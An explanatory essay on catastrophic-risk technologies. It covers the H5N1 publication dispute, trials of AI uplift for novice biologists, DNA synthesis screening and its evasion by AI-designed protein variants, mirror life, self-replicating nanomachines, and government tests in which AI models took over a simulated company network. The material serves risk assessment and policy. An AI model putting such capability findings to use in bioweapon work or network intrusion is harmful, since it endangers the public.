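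The H5N1 dispute went further, because officials intervened before publication. By 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both using American public money, had made versions of bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. That December the biosecurity board, fearing an accident or a deliberate release, advised publishing the papers without the details others would need to repeat the work. Defenders of full publication said health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry. They also pointed out that nobody had a working system for sharing the details only with people who had good reason to see them.

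A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the American board examined revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six to support publication of Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that year. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad. A court upheld the demand in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether export law can apply to basic science.

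American rules have changed several times since then. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review research of this type. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Officials announced a broader policy in 2024, but a May 2025 executive order called for replacing it before it had taken full effect. Because these rules apply mostly through research grants, the government can use them to stop a university laboratory from starting an experiment, but they do very little to restrain a group that doesn't seek government funding.

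### Does AI supply the missing skill?

Uplift is how much a tool raises someone's chance of completing a task. A lack of skill has so far held beginners back. If AI gave them that skill, the number of capable people could grow quickly, and the risk would grow with it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory test so far of whether AI helps novices do biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that stand in for the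 steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Both groups did much worse than the 27 and 12 per cent that forecasters and subject experts had expected, and the AI group fell further short.

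With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with anything from AI slightly hindering beginners to it more than doubling their chances.

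Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the other group, where 55 per cent did. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

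The 55 per cent figure also matters for the argument about tacit skill. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise unhealthy cultures, skills that people supposedly have to learn from a mentor. More than half of the beginners managed it with a web browser, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected.

Missing skill may not have been the main reason for failure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the harder tasks. They found that only 29 people in the AI group began the lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) finished. The hands-on work had looked like the obstacle because the original analysis compared those 12 with the 56 people it counted as requesting the right materials. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials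 and then used those, often after bad advice from a model.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is an upper bound, and people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that part of the failure came from poor advice rather than poor lab technique, and AI companies are improving that advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

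Tests on computers have shown much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding exercises from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Uplift for written plans seems to fall between the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past studies, including a 2024 exercise in which AI gave planning teams no significant advantage over the web alone and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times.

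AI models alone now do better than beginners who use them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about failed experiments, experts averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own fields. Hindustan Times reports that beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, while recent models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The beginners may not have used those same models, but the gap suggests that they failed to use good answers, perhaps because they could not tell them from bad ones.

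AI agents find it harder to choose the next experiment than to interpret earlier ones. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work up to a decision, and compared the agents' choice of the next experiment with what the laboratory had done. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, though this is a company's own test with only 20 tasks. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. This looks like a weakness that developers could fix.

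Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The newest human trial, in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tested only written plans. Ten beginners used a new model, Beam, and ten others used an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. An expert scored the plans, and nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. The sample is too small to show a difference between the models, and because everyone had one of the two, the trial did not measure how much AI helps beyond the internet alone.

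### Why developers are more worried than the trial suggests

AI companies have concluded that some of their models are dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon from start to finish.

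Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of that evaluation, reports that one reason was the model's ability to give specific, actionable information that might save even experts time. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that the company concluded the later Mythos 5.1 had still not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

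All of this is consistent with the results of Hong and colleagues. Their participants used models from mid-2025, while Anthropic was assessing models from 2026. They counted beginners who finished a laboratory task, while CB-1 depends heavily on the quality of a model's information, which might be useless to most beginners but valuable to a biology graduate who has already done similar work. The standard of evidence also differs. A trial finds an effect only if the data are hard to explain without one, whereas a cautious company adds safeguards when it can no longer rule an effect out, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did in 2025. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is too wide to establish uplift or to rule it out.

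The thresholds also deserve some suspicion, because the company that sells the model defines them and decides whether the model meets them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026. The older text referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer one requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version seems to set a higher bar. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 adds that the finding relies on evaluations that need a great deal of expert labour, and that the newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers dates from May 2026. Outsiders would therefore find it difficult to repeat the judgement.

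In response to the danger, Anthropic controls access by user. Its *System Card* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. This approach protects against misuse only while no comparable model is available without such limits.

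### Synthetic DNA as a choke point

If advice is getting better and cheaper, it makes sense to guard the step where someone has to turn a digital sequence into a molecule. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) call synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding choke point for biotechnology. Nearly every modern laboratory buys them from a few kinds of company, which receive the order before anything dangerous exists.

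Screening software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. When it finds a match, staff check the customer, the institution and the intended use. Most matches are innocent, because vaccine researchers and diagnostic companies often order pieces of pathogens. The checks cost money and delay some orders, and suppliers occasionally have to refuse a sale.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol, has long estimated that they account for about 80 per cent of world capacity. This industry estimate measures volume, whereas Monrad and colleagues count companies. Their goal is for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Counting companies is more useful here, since an attacker would look for the most careless supplier. Monrad and colleagues' other goals, which a good system has to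 balance, are that 90 per cent of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, that legitimate customers get DNA cheaply and easily, and that outsiders cannot tell which companies might let an order through.

When a laboratory uses a benchtop synthesiser, no supplier's staff see the sequence, so the check has to happen inside the machine. Under the American policy of November 2026, new synthesisers must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are a harder problem. The government encourages manufacturers to take back or exchange these machines but does not require it.

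AI poses a different problem for screening software, which has mostly looked for sequences that resemble those already on a list. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce altered versions of proteins of concern that some screening programs failed to recognise. The team never made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked. It reported the weakness to the software developers and the US government well before publication, and the developers improved their programs. The improved programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to keep their function. The researchers withheld the most sensitive data and arranged for an independent body to decide who could see it.

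The study showed that design tools had overtaken screening programs, and that a few organisations could fix most of the problem in months. It was also published in a way that nobody had managed to arrange for the H5N1 papers. But the fix only helped suppliers that used the updated programs, and the next generation of design tools will need another. Predicting what a sequence does would be a more lasting solution. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, notes that American rules were due to switch to this approach on 13 October 2026, before the government had issued the guidance it had promised. Three weeks later a new policy replaced those rules.

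### Who has to screen at the end of 2026

The earlier American rules came from an April 2024 framework that made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. A May 2025 order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

Its main advance is verification. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the old framework, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems, including by mock attacks. Suppliers must verify customers and keep records for at least eight years, and suspicious orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the penalties are serious,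 since an offender can lose federal funding for up to five years and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

Biosecurity specialists have mostly welcomed the policy but doubted its reach. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Science*, gives several of their reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wonders whether NIST will get enough money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objects that the rules apply only in the United States and focus on one of several routes. She would put more into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate.

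The policy is an executive measure that another president could withdraw, and it covers only people who take federal research money. Covering everyone else would require a law. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers. It would also create a site at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A related bill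 is before the House of Representatives. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 if this Congress does not pass them.

The European Commission proposed mandatory screening of DNA orders in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it becomes law. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 that suppliers should screen orders and laboratories should buy from suppliers that do. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, regulates buyers. It requires the registration of listed equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace them, and it forbids individuals to own them. It does not expressly require suppliers to screen DNA orders.

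National rules leave a gap because DNA can be mailed across borders. Hopkins thinks American rules could still spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. This has worked for other products, but it depends on suppliers wanting American business enough to comply. A supplier that serves only its home market, or only private customers, would have no reason to change.

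### Mirror life and restraint in advance

Screening, like the rules that followed H5N1, came after the capability it was meant to control. Mirror life is a rare case in which scientists have tried to stop dangerous work before anyone could do it.

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but organisms on Earth use only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some reversed molecules, which interest drug companies because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one or is close to doing so.

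In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, so they might largely miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it found enough food, it could spread through soil, crops, animals and people with little to stop it. The scientists acknowledged great uncertainty and estimated that creating one was at least a decade away, even with heavy investment. They asked funders not to support any attempt unless strong evidence emerged that the organism would be safe, but saw no reason to restrict most work on mirror molecules.

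In Bostrom's terms, mirror life is mainly a Type-0 vulnerability, a hidden danger in research that people pursue for good reasons. Some of the scientists who warned about it had been pursuing it themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had worked towards a mirror cell and gave the project up. The group also faced a version of Szilard's dilemma, because warning of the danger would also show everyone where to look. It published a technical report of about 300 pages because it judged the capability distant enough that open criticism would do more good than secrecy. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

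So far the restraint appears to have held, without a central authority or a binding ban specific to mirror life. But conditions were close to ideal. The work would need rare expertise and a lot of money, so a few funders can block it. No company was close to earning anything from a mirror bacterium, and the people who gave up the work lost little more than an interesting project.

Decisions about the intermediate steps toward a mirror cell are harder. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, would let chemists produce mirror drugs far more easily, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Scientists who oppose building a mirror cell are divided over whether to build the ribosome.

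## Nanotechnology: self-replicating machines and desktop manufacturing

Nobody knows whether self-replicating machines, the most feared form of nanotechnology, would work at all. They are more speculative than mirror bacteria, which would be a variant of organisms that already exist. Engineers and chemists have argued since the 1980s about whether such machines are possible, using calculations, analogies and a few small experiments.

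### Four levels

Eric Drexler, the American engineer who did most to popularise nanotechnology, complained to Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, that the term now often refers to materials science and device fabrication largely unrelated to his proposal. He had proposed atomically precise manufacturing, in which arrays of tiny devices guide reactive molecules into place. Peterson and colleagues distinguish the two using a four-level scale from earlier work by Drexler and Dennis Pamlin.

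| Level | What it includes | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical synthesis, nanomaterials, chip-making, biotechnology | Large industries |
| 2 | Large molecules that assemble themselves precisely, and mechanical placement of atoms | Laboratory work, mostly slow and small |
| 3 | Molecular systems that make other things, copied from biology or built as machines | Common in living cells, primitive elsewhere |
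| 4 | Fast, large-scale atomically precise manufacturing | Hypothetical |

Peterson and colleagues associate catastrophic risk with Level 4, which in 2017 they thought was decades away. They say people have not seen such risks at the earlier levels. That can't be right for all of Level 1, which includes biotechnology, but it is fair for the non-living materials that most people now call nanotechnology.

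Those materials raise the more familiar problem of possible harm to health and the environment. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes a broad consensus only on the need to investigate these effects of nanoparticles. Some long carbon nanotubes, for instance, have caused asbestos-like damage in mice. Nanotubes might also injure workers who inhale them, although they cannot replicate themselves.

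### Grey goo

The catastrophic scenario comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which proposed the "assembler", a machine with a simple computer, a set of instructions and arms that bond atoms together one at a time. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle compare it to a factory shrunk to smaller than a cell. Drexler assumed that each arm would place a million atoms per second, which he considered slow for something so small.

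Even at that speed, one assembler would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of carbon. Drexler therefore wanted assemblers that would first build more assemblers. He allowed a generous billion atoms for a complete machine, so copying one would take a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy makes further copies, one machine becomes 2^(*t*/1000) machines after *t* seconds. Ten hours allows 36 doublings:

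2^36 ≈ 68.7 billion

If they consisted mostly of carbon, these 68.7 billion machines would together weigh about a milligram. About eight hours later they would weigh a ton, and before the end of the second day they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler knew that the raw materials would run out long before then, and bacteria, which can double nearly as quickly, have not overrun the planet. Still, a population growing at this rate might become too large to stop soon after it was too small to notice.

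Drexler feared that replicators built from better parts than proteins would outcompete living things, as transistors displaced vacuum tubes. Tough machines that could feed on anything might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Enthusiasts named this the "grey goo problem", and Drexler concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." Joy's essay later brought the scenario to a much wider public.

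### What would slow a runaway replicator

Freitas (2000) tested the scenario against physics in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He had a stake in the answer because he worked for Zyvex, a company that hoped to develop molecular manufacturing, but he stated his assumptions, so others can check them.

He first considered what replicators would use as raw material. Rock contains only about 320 parts per million of carbon and very little usable energy, whereas living matter is about 23 per cent carbon by weight and also supplies energy. Carbon-based replicators would therefore consume plants, animals and microbes. If nothing else slowed it, a replicator that copied itself in 100 seconds could convert the whole biosphere in just over two hours.

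Travel time and a shortage of sulphur would slow the replicators down. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the globe, although releasing them in many places could shorten that to hours. Published designs also need much more sulphur than living things contain. Waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, unless a designer found a way to use less.

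Waste heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. The world's living matter weighs roughly 5 × 10^15 kilograms, so in his estimate the final round of copying would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. An Earth 4 degrees Celsius warmer would radiate about 10^16 watts more than it does now. Keeping the warming to 4 degrees would therefore take

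5 × 10^23 J ÷ 10^16 W = 5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 20 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet more and give themselves away sooner.

The 20-month estimate depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might cut the waste heat a thousandfold, in which case the final round could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. Freitas answered that no known design was nearly that efficient.

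His scenario for airborne replicators is less comforting. Machines that ran on air and sunlight would be very difficult to build, but one machine and its copies could cover the sky in two days. Existing instruments can detect a 1 per cent dimming of the sun, but the sky would be completely covered only about three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might provide an earlier warning.

Freitas's analysis makes grey goo look slower and more visible than Drexler's calculation did, and he concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every scenario early enough for defenders to respond. This depends on constant surveillance of the air, land and seabed, and on defenders already having machines as sophisticated as the ones they have to stop.

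### From accidents to misuse

Freitas also thought that a replicator able to eat the biosphere was highly unlikely to arise by accident, because building one would take a long and deliberate effort. Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, arguing that making useful products would not require free-living replicators at all. Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that systems that do not replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient.

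A free-living replicator has to find raw materials, break them down, carry its own instructions and survive outdoors. A machine fixed inside a factory does not need to do any of this, because it receives purified chemicals and power from outside and takes its instructions from a separate computer. It stops if any of these supplies stops. Small devices would make small parts, and larger devices would join those into bigger parts and then a finished product, all inside a box that might fit on a desk.

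Manufacturing could still grow exponentially, because a factory could build the parts of another factory. If each made one copy a day, a single factory would become about a billion in a month. But people would have to supply each new factory and switch it on, which would prevent the runaway accident. The technology could still proliferate very quickly, since anyone who owned a factory could make another for somebody else.

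Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from strategic competition. Peterson and colleagues agree that even at Level 4, society should worry less about accidents than about deliberate abuse, including the deliberate building of the replicators that Phoenix and Drexler considered unnecessary. Freitas expected defenders to have several advantages while hostile replicators were still multiplying, partly because wrecking a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one. But if the replicators stopped multiplying and only destroyed living things, most of those advantages would disappear, and the outcome would depend on what the defenders had prepared.

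### Small groups and states

Most of the misuse Drexler described in 1986 was by states. He expected a government with assemblers to copy its existing weapons in superior materials, in vast quantities and perhaps within days. It could also fill its territory with miniature surveillance devices. With advanced AI and factories that needed no workers, it would no longer depend on its people, and he feared that a totalitarian government might then kill them. A single government with a monopoly on the technology could do all of this, so these dangers are as much an argument against central control as for it.

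Other misuses could involve small groups. Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* warns of coordinated swarms of billions of insect-sized drones, and of desktop factories that would make separating uranium isotopes as easy as 3D printing is today. Drexler co-founded the institute, a Californian non-profit, to promote nanotechnology, so its warnings do not come from opponents of the field. But it presents the isotope example only as a possibility and gives no worked design.

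Nuclear weapons are easier to control because uranium isotopes are hard to separate. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so enriching uranium has required large, specialised plants that inspectors can look for. Cheap, compact equipment would remove much of that protection, and the spread of one technology would have undermined the controls on another. It would probably help a small state before it helped a terrorist group, because whoever used it would still need uranium and a working bomb.

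Small groups are very unlikely to develop Level 4 nanotechnology themselves, but they might get hold of it after somebody else developed it, as less skilled attackers did with Stuxnet. One safeguard would be to build factories that make only approved products. American policy will require similar checks in new benchtop DNA synthesisers. Unlike a synthesiser, however, a factory could make copies of itself, so the safeguard would have to work almost perfectly to prevent a single unrestricted factory from producing more.

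### The feasibility dispute

The best-known critic of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections to machines that place atoms one at a time. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that controlling a reaction means controlling all the atoms around it, and the many arms this would take would not fit because they are made of atoms themselves. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might bond to the arm carrying it so that it could not be released.

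Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed out that a cell's enzymes and ribosomes bring reactive molecules together in the right position without them. When the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley took up this example. He said that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry of that kind can make the materials of living things but not steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his factories would guide molecules with machinery rather than enzymes, and without a liquid.

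Cells prove that molecular machines can build complicated things, including copies of themselves, so Smalley could not rule out the general idea. But Drexler's factories would have to build hard materials quickly by mechanical positioning, and the example of cells does not prove that this is possible. In 2003, researchers at Osaka University used only the mechanical force of a microscope's tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. This is limited evidence for Drexler's view of the basic chemistry, but it does not show that such a factory could be built.

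In 2004 a review for the British government by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that self-replicating nanomachines would be developed in the foreseeable future, and concentrated on the safety of nanoparticles. The US National Research Council was more equivocal in 2006, judging that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that molecular manufacturing might eventually reach. It recommended experiments. That judgment still seems the fairest, because neither proponents nor sceptics have done the experiments that would settle the question.

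### What laboratories can build, and what AI adds

Scientists have been able to position individual atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler at IBM spelled out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. The technique has since become useful for building quantum computers. In December 2025, the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported in *Nature* a processor with eleven qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, built around phosphorus atoms that it had placed in silicon with close to atomic precision. The method suits products that need only a few atoms in exactly the right places, but not those that need 10^22 of them.

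Progress towards artificial Level 3 systems has been slower. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome can add about 20 a second. Nobody has publicly demonstrated anything like a Level 4 factory.

AI has made the most difference to protein design, the route Drexler expected engineers to take first. He noted in 1986 that the best computer programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict this for most proteins, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. In 2025 Baker's laboratory reported in *Science* that it had used AI to design working enzymes that break a common type of chemical bond. These enzymes are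 impressive molecular devices, but they are made of protein and work in water, so they do not answer Smalley's objection.

AI also speeds up simulation. In May 2025, Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations for training AI models. Models trained on it can estimate atomic behavior thousands of times faster than the original calculations can. Researchers could use them to reject bad designs much sooner, but would still have to build the good ones.

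As a result, forecasts of advanced nanotechnology have become closely tied to forecasts of AI. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, treats nanotechnology as the last stage of an AI-driven industrial expansion, after AI has directed human workers and then run robot factories. Someone who expects AI systems to do decades of research in a few years should not take much comfort from Peterson and colleagues' 2017 estimate of "decades". But this inference about AI is not evidence that anyone has found a practical way to build the machines.

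### Designing ahead

Drexler expected something like this split between design and construction, which he called "design-ahead". Since atoms of the same kind are identical and their behaviour is well understood, engineers could simulate an atomically precise machine long before they had the tools to make it. He thought AI would widen the gap. In his book, he imagines a computer the size of a coffee mug that does a year of a human engineer's work every ten seconds.

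Defenders could use the delay to study weapons that nobody could yet build and to design protection against them, including what Drexler called an "active shield", a network of defensive machines. They could publish the designs so that rival countries could check them. Biologists have rarely had this opportunity, because the diseases they need to defend against often already exist.

A library of finished designs would also make the first working factory far more valuable, because the country that built it could start producing weapons at once instead of spending years developing them. Drexler thought that country might gain a decisive military advantage with unprecedented speed. Knowing this, rivals might each prefer that everyone hold back, but attack first out of fear that another country was about to finish its factory.

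Peterson and colleagues call this a "Hobbesian trap" and admit they have no simple answer. They would like all countries to deploy a shared defence simultaneously, but doubt that anyone will use the design-ahead period so well. In Bostrom's terms, this is a Type-2a vulnerability, and keeping the technology away from small groups would not help prevent it.

### How much should it count now?

The argument for control depends on small groups becoming able to cause a catastrophe. Biotechnology gives some reason to expect that, but nanotechnology currently adds very little. There is no Level 4 product to license and no known scarce input to guard. Rules broad enough to cover every possible route to Level 4 would mainly restrict Level 1 products such as medicines, coatings and computer chips. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) describes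 one such proposal. The campaign group ETC, which learned of these dangers through Joy's essay, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until researchers had resolved the safety issues.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle argue that a ban would make the world more dangerous, because it would fail and would hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences. They seem too confident that it would fail. Restraint over mirror life has held so far, and the most ambitious nanotechnology shares the features that made that restraint possible. But protein design and chip-making, which also lead towards Level 4, lack those features, and no government would readily give them up.

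In 1986, Drexler considered a worldwide ban on AI research. He thought that stopping research in one country would at most let others take the lead, as it would with molecular technology. In his view, only an immensely powerful world state could stop AI research everywhere, and that solution would be appallingly dangerous. Such a state would be even harder to justify for nanotechnology today, because it would have its full power from the start, while the danger it was meant to prevent might be decades away or physically impossible.

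Waiting until somebody builds a factory is also risky because, if Drexler is right about the speed of the transition, governments might have days to agree on rules that normally take years. That is a good reason to do the cheap work early. Peterson and colleagues recommend a quantitative risk assessment now, because it would show what people most need to find out. Better computer security and defences against engineered disease would also help protect against nanotechnology, and both are worth having even if it never arrives.

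Stronger measures could wait for a definite warning sign. The most informative sign would be an artificial system, outside a living cell, that could make most of its own working parts. It would show that the exponential growth in Drexler's calculation was physically possible for machines, probably while they were still slow and confined to a few laboratories. A secret programme might hide such a result, so governments would need some idea of who was working on it. But they could learn a good deal from grants, patents and publications without monitoring everyone who owns a laboratory.

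## Computing: software that copies freely and chips that do not

A government would learn little about the spread of computing by watching a few laboratories, because billions of people already own computers. People can copy published software freely, and nobody can recall it. The most advanced chips, however, have to be manufactured, and only a handful of factories make them.

AI depends on both software and chips. A model's weights, or trained parameters, are stored as a large file. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a leading model from the Chinese company Z.ai has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model usually takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months.

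The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can copy, run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests over the internet. A government that wants to limit who has a dangerous model can therefore restrict access to chips before anyone trains it, or restrict the weights before anyone publishes them, but it has very few options once the weights are public.

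### How an elite tool becomes common

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially admitted it. Its makers used several software flaws that almost nobody else knew about and detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment.

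Stuxnet also infected many computers outside the plant, so outsiders obtained copies. Security companies analyzed it and published their findings to help people defend themselves, but criminals could read them too. Other malicious software soon exploited one of the Windows flaws that had helped Stuxnet spread. Microsoft issued a fix in August 2010. Six years later, the security company Kaspersky found that almost a quarter of its users who had faced this general type of attack had been attacked through that flaw.

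The less skilled attackers whom Peterson and colleagues describe could reuse the code that worked against ordinary Windows computers, but the code that sabotaged centrifuges was of little use to anyone not attacking similar centrifuges.

A leak can speed up the spread of hacking tools. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools obtained from the US National Security Agency. Within eleven weeks, attackers had used one of them in two worldwide outbreaks, WannaCry and NotPetya. The White House estimated that NotPetya alone caused about $10 billion of damage.

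That is still far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, and no cyber attack has killed people on anything like that scale. A long failure of electricity or water supplies might kill that many, but nobody has shown that a small group could cause one and keep it going. Past cyber attacks therefore only weakly support the claim that small groups will be able to cause a catastrophe. The stronger reasons for concern are that attackers can reuse software so easily, and that AI might let them create new attacks or help them with other weapons, such as biological ones.

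### What AI adds to cyber attacks

The people who reused Stuxnet's methods needed somebody else to invent them first. AI could remove that limit by supplying the skill itself.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Some of its tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

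These exercises test skills separately, but a real attack may require dozens of steps in the right order. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of it and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

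| Model | Weights | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Closed | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 |

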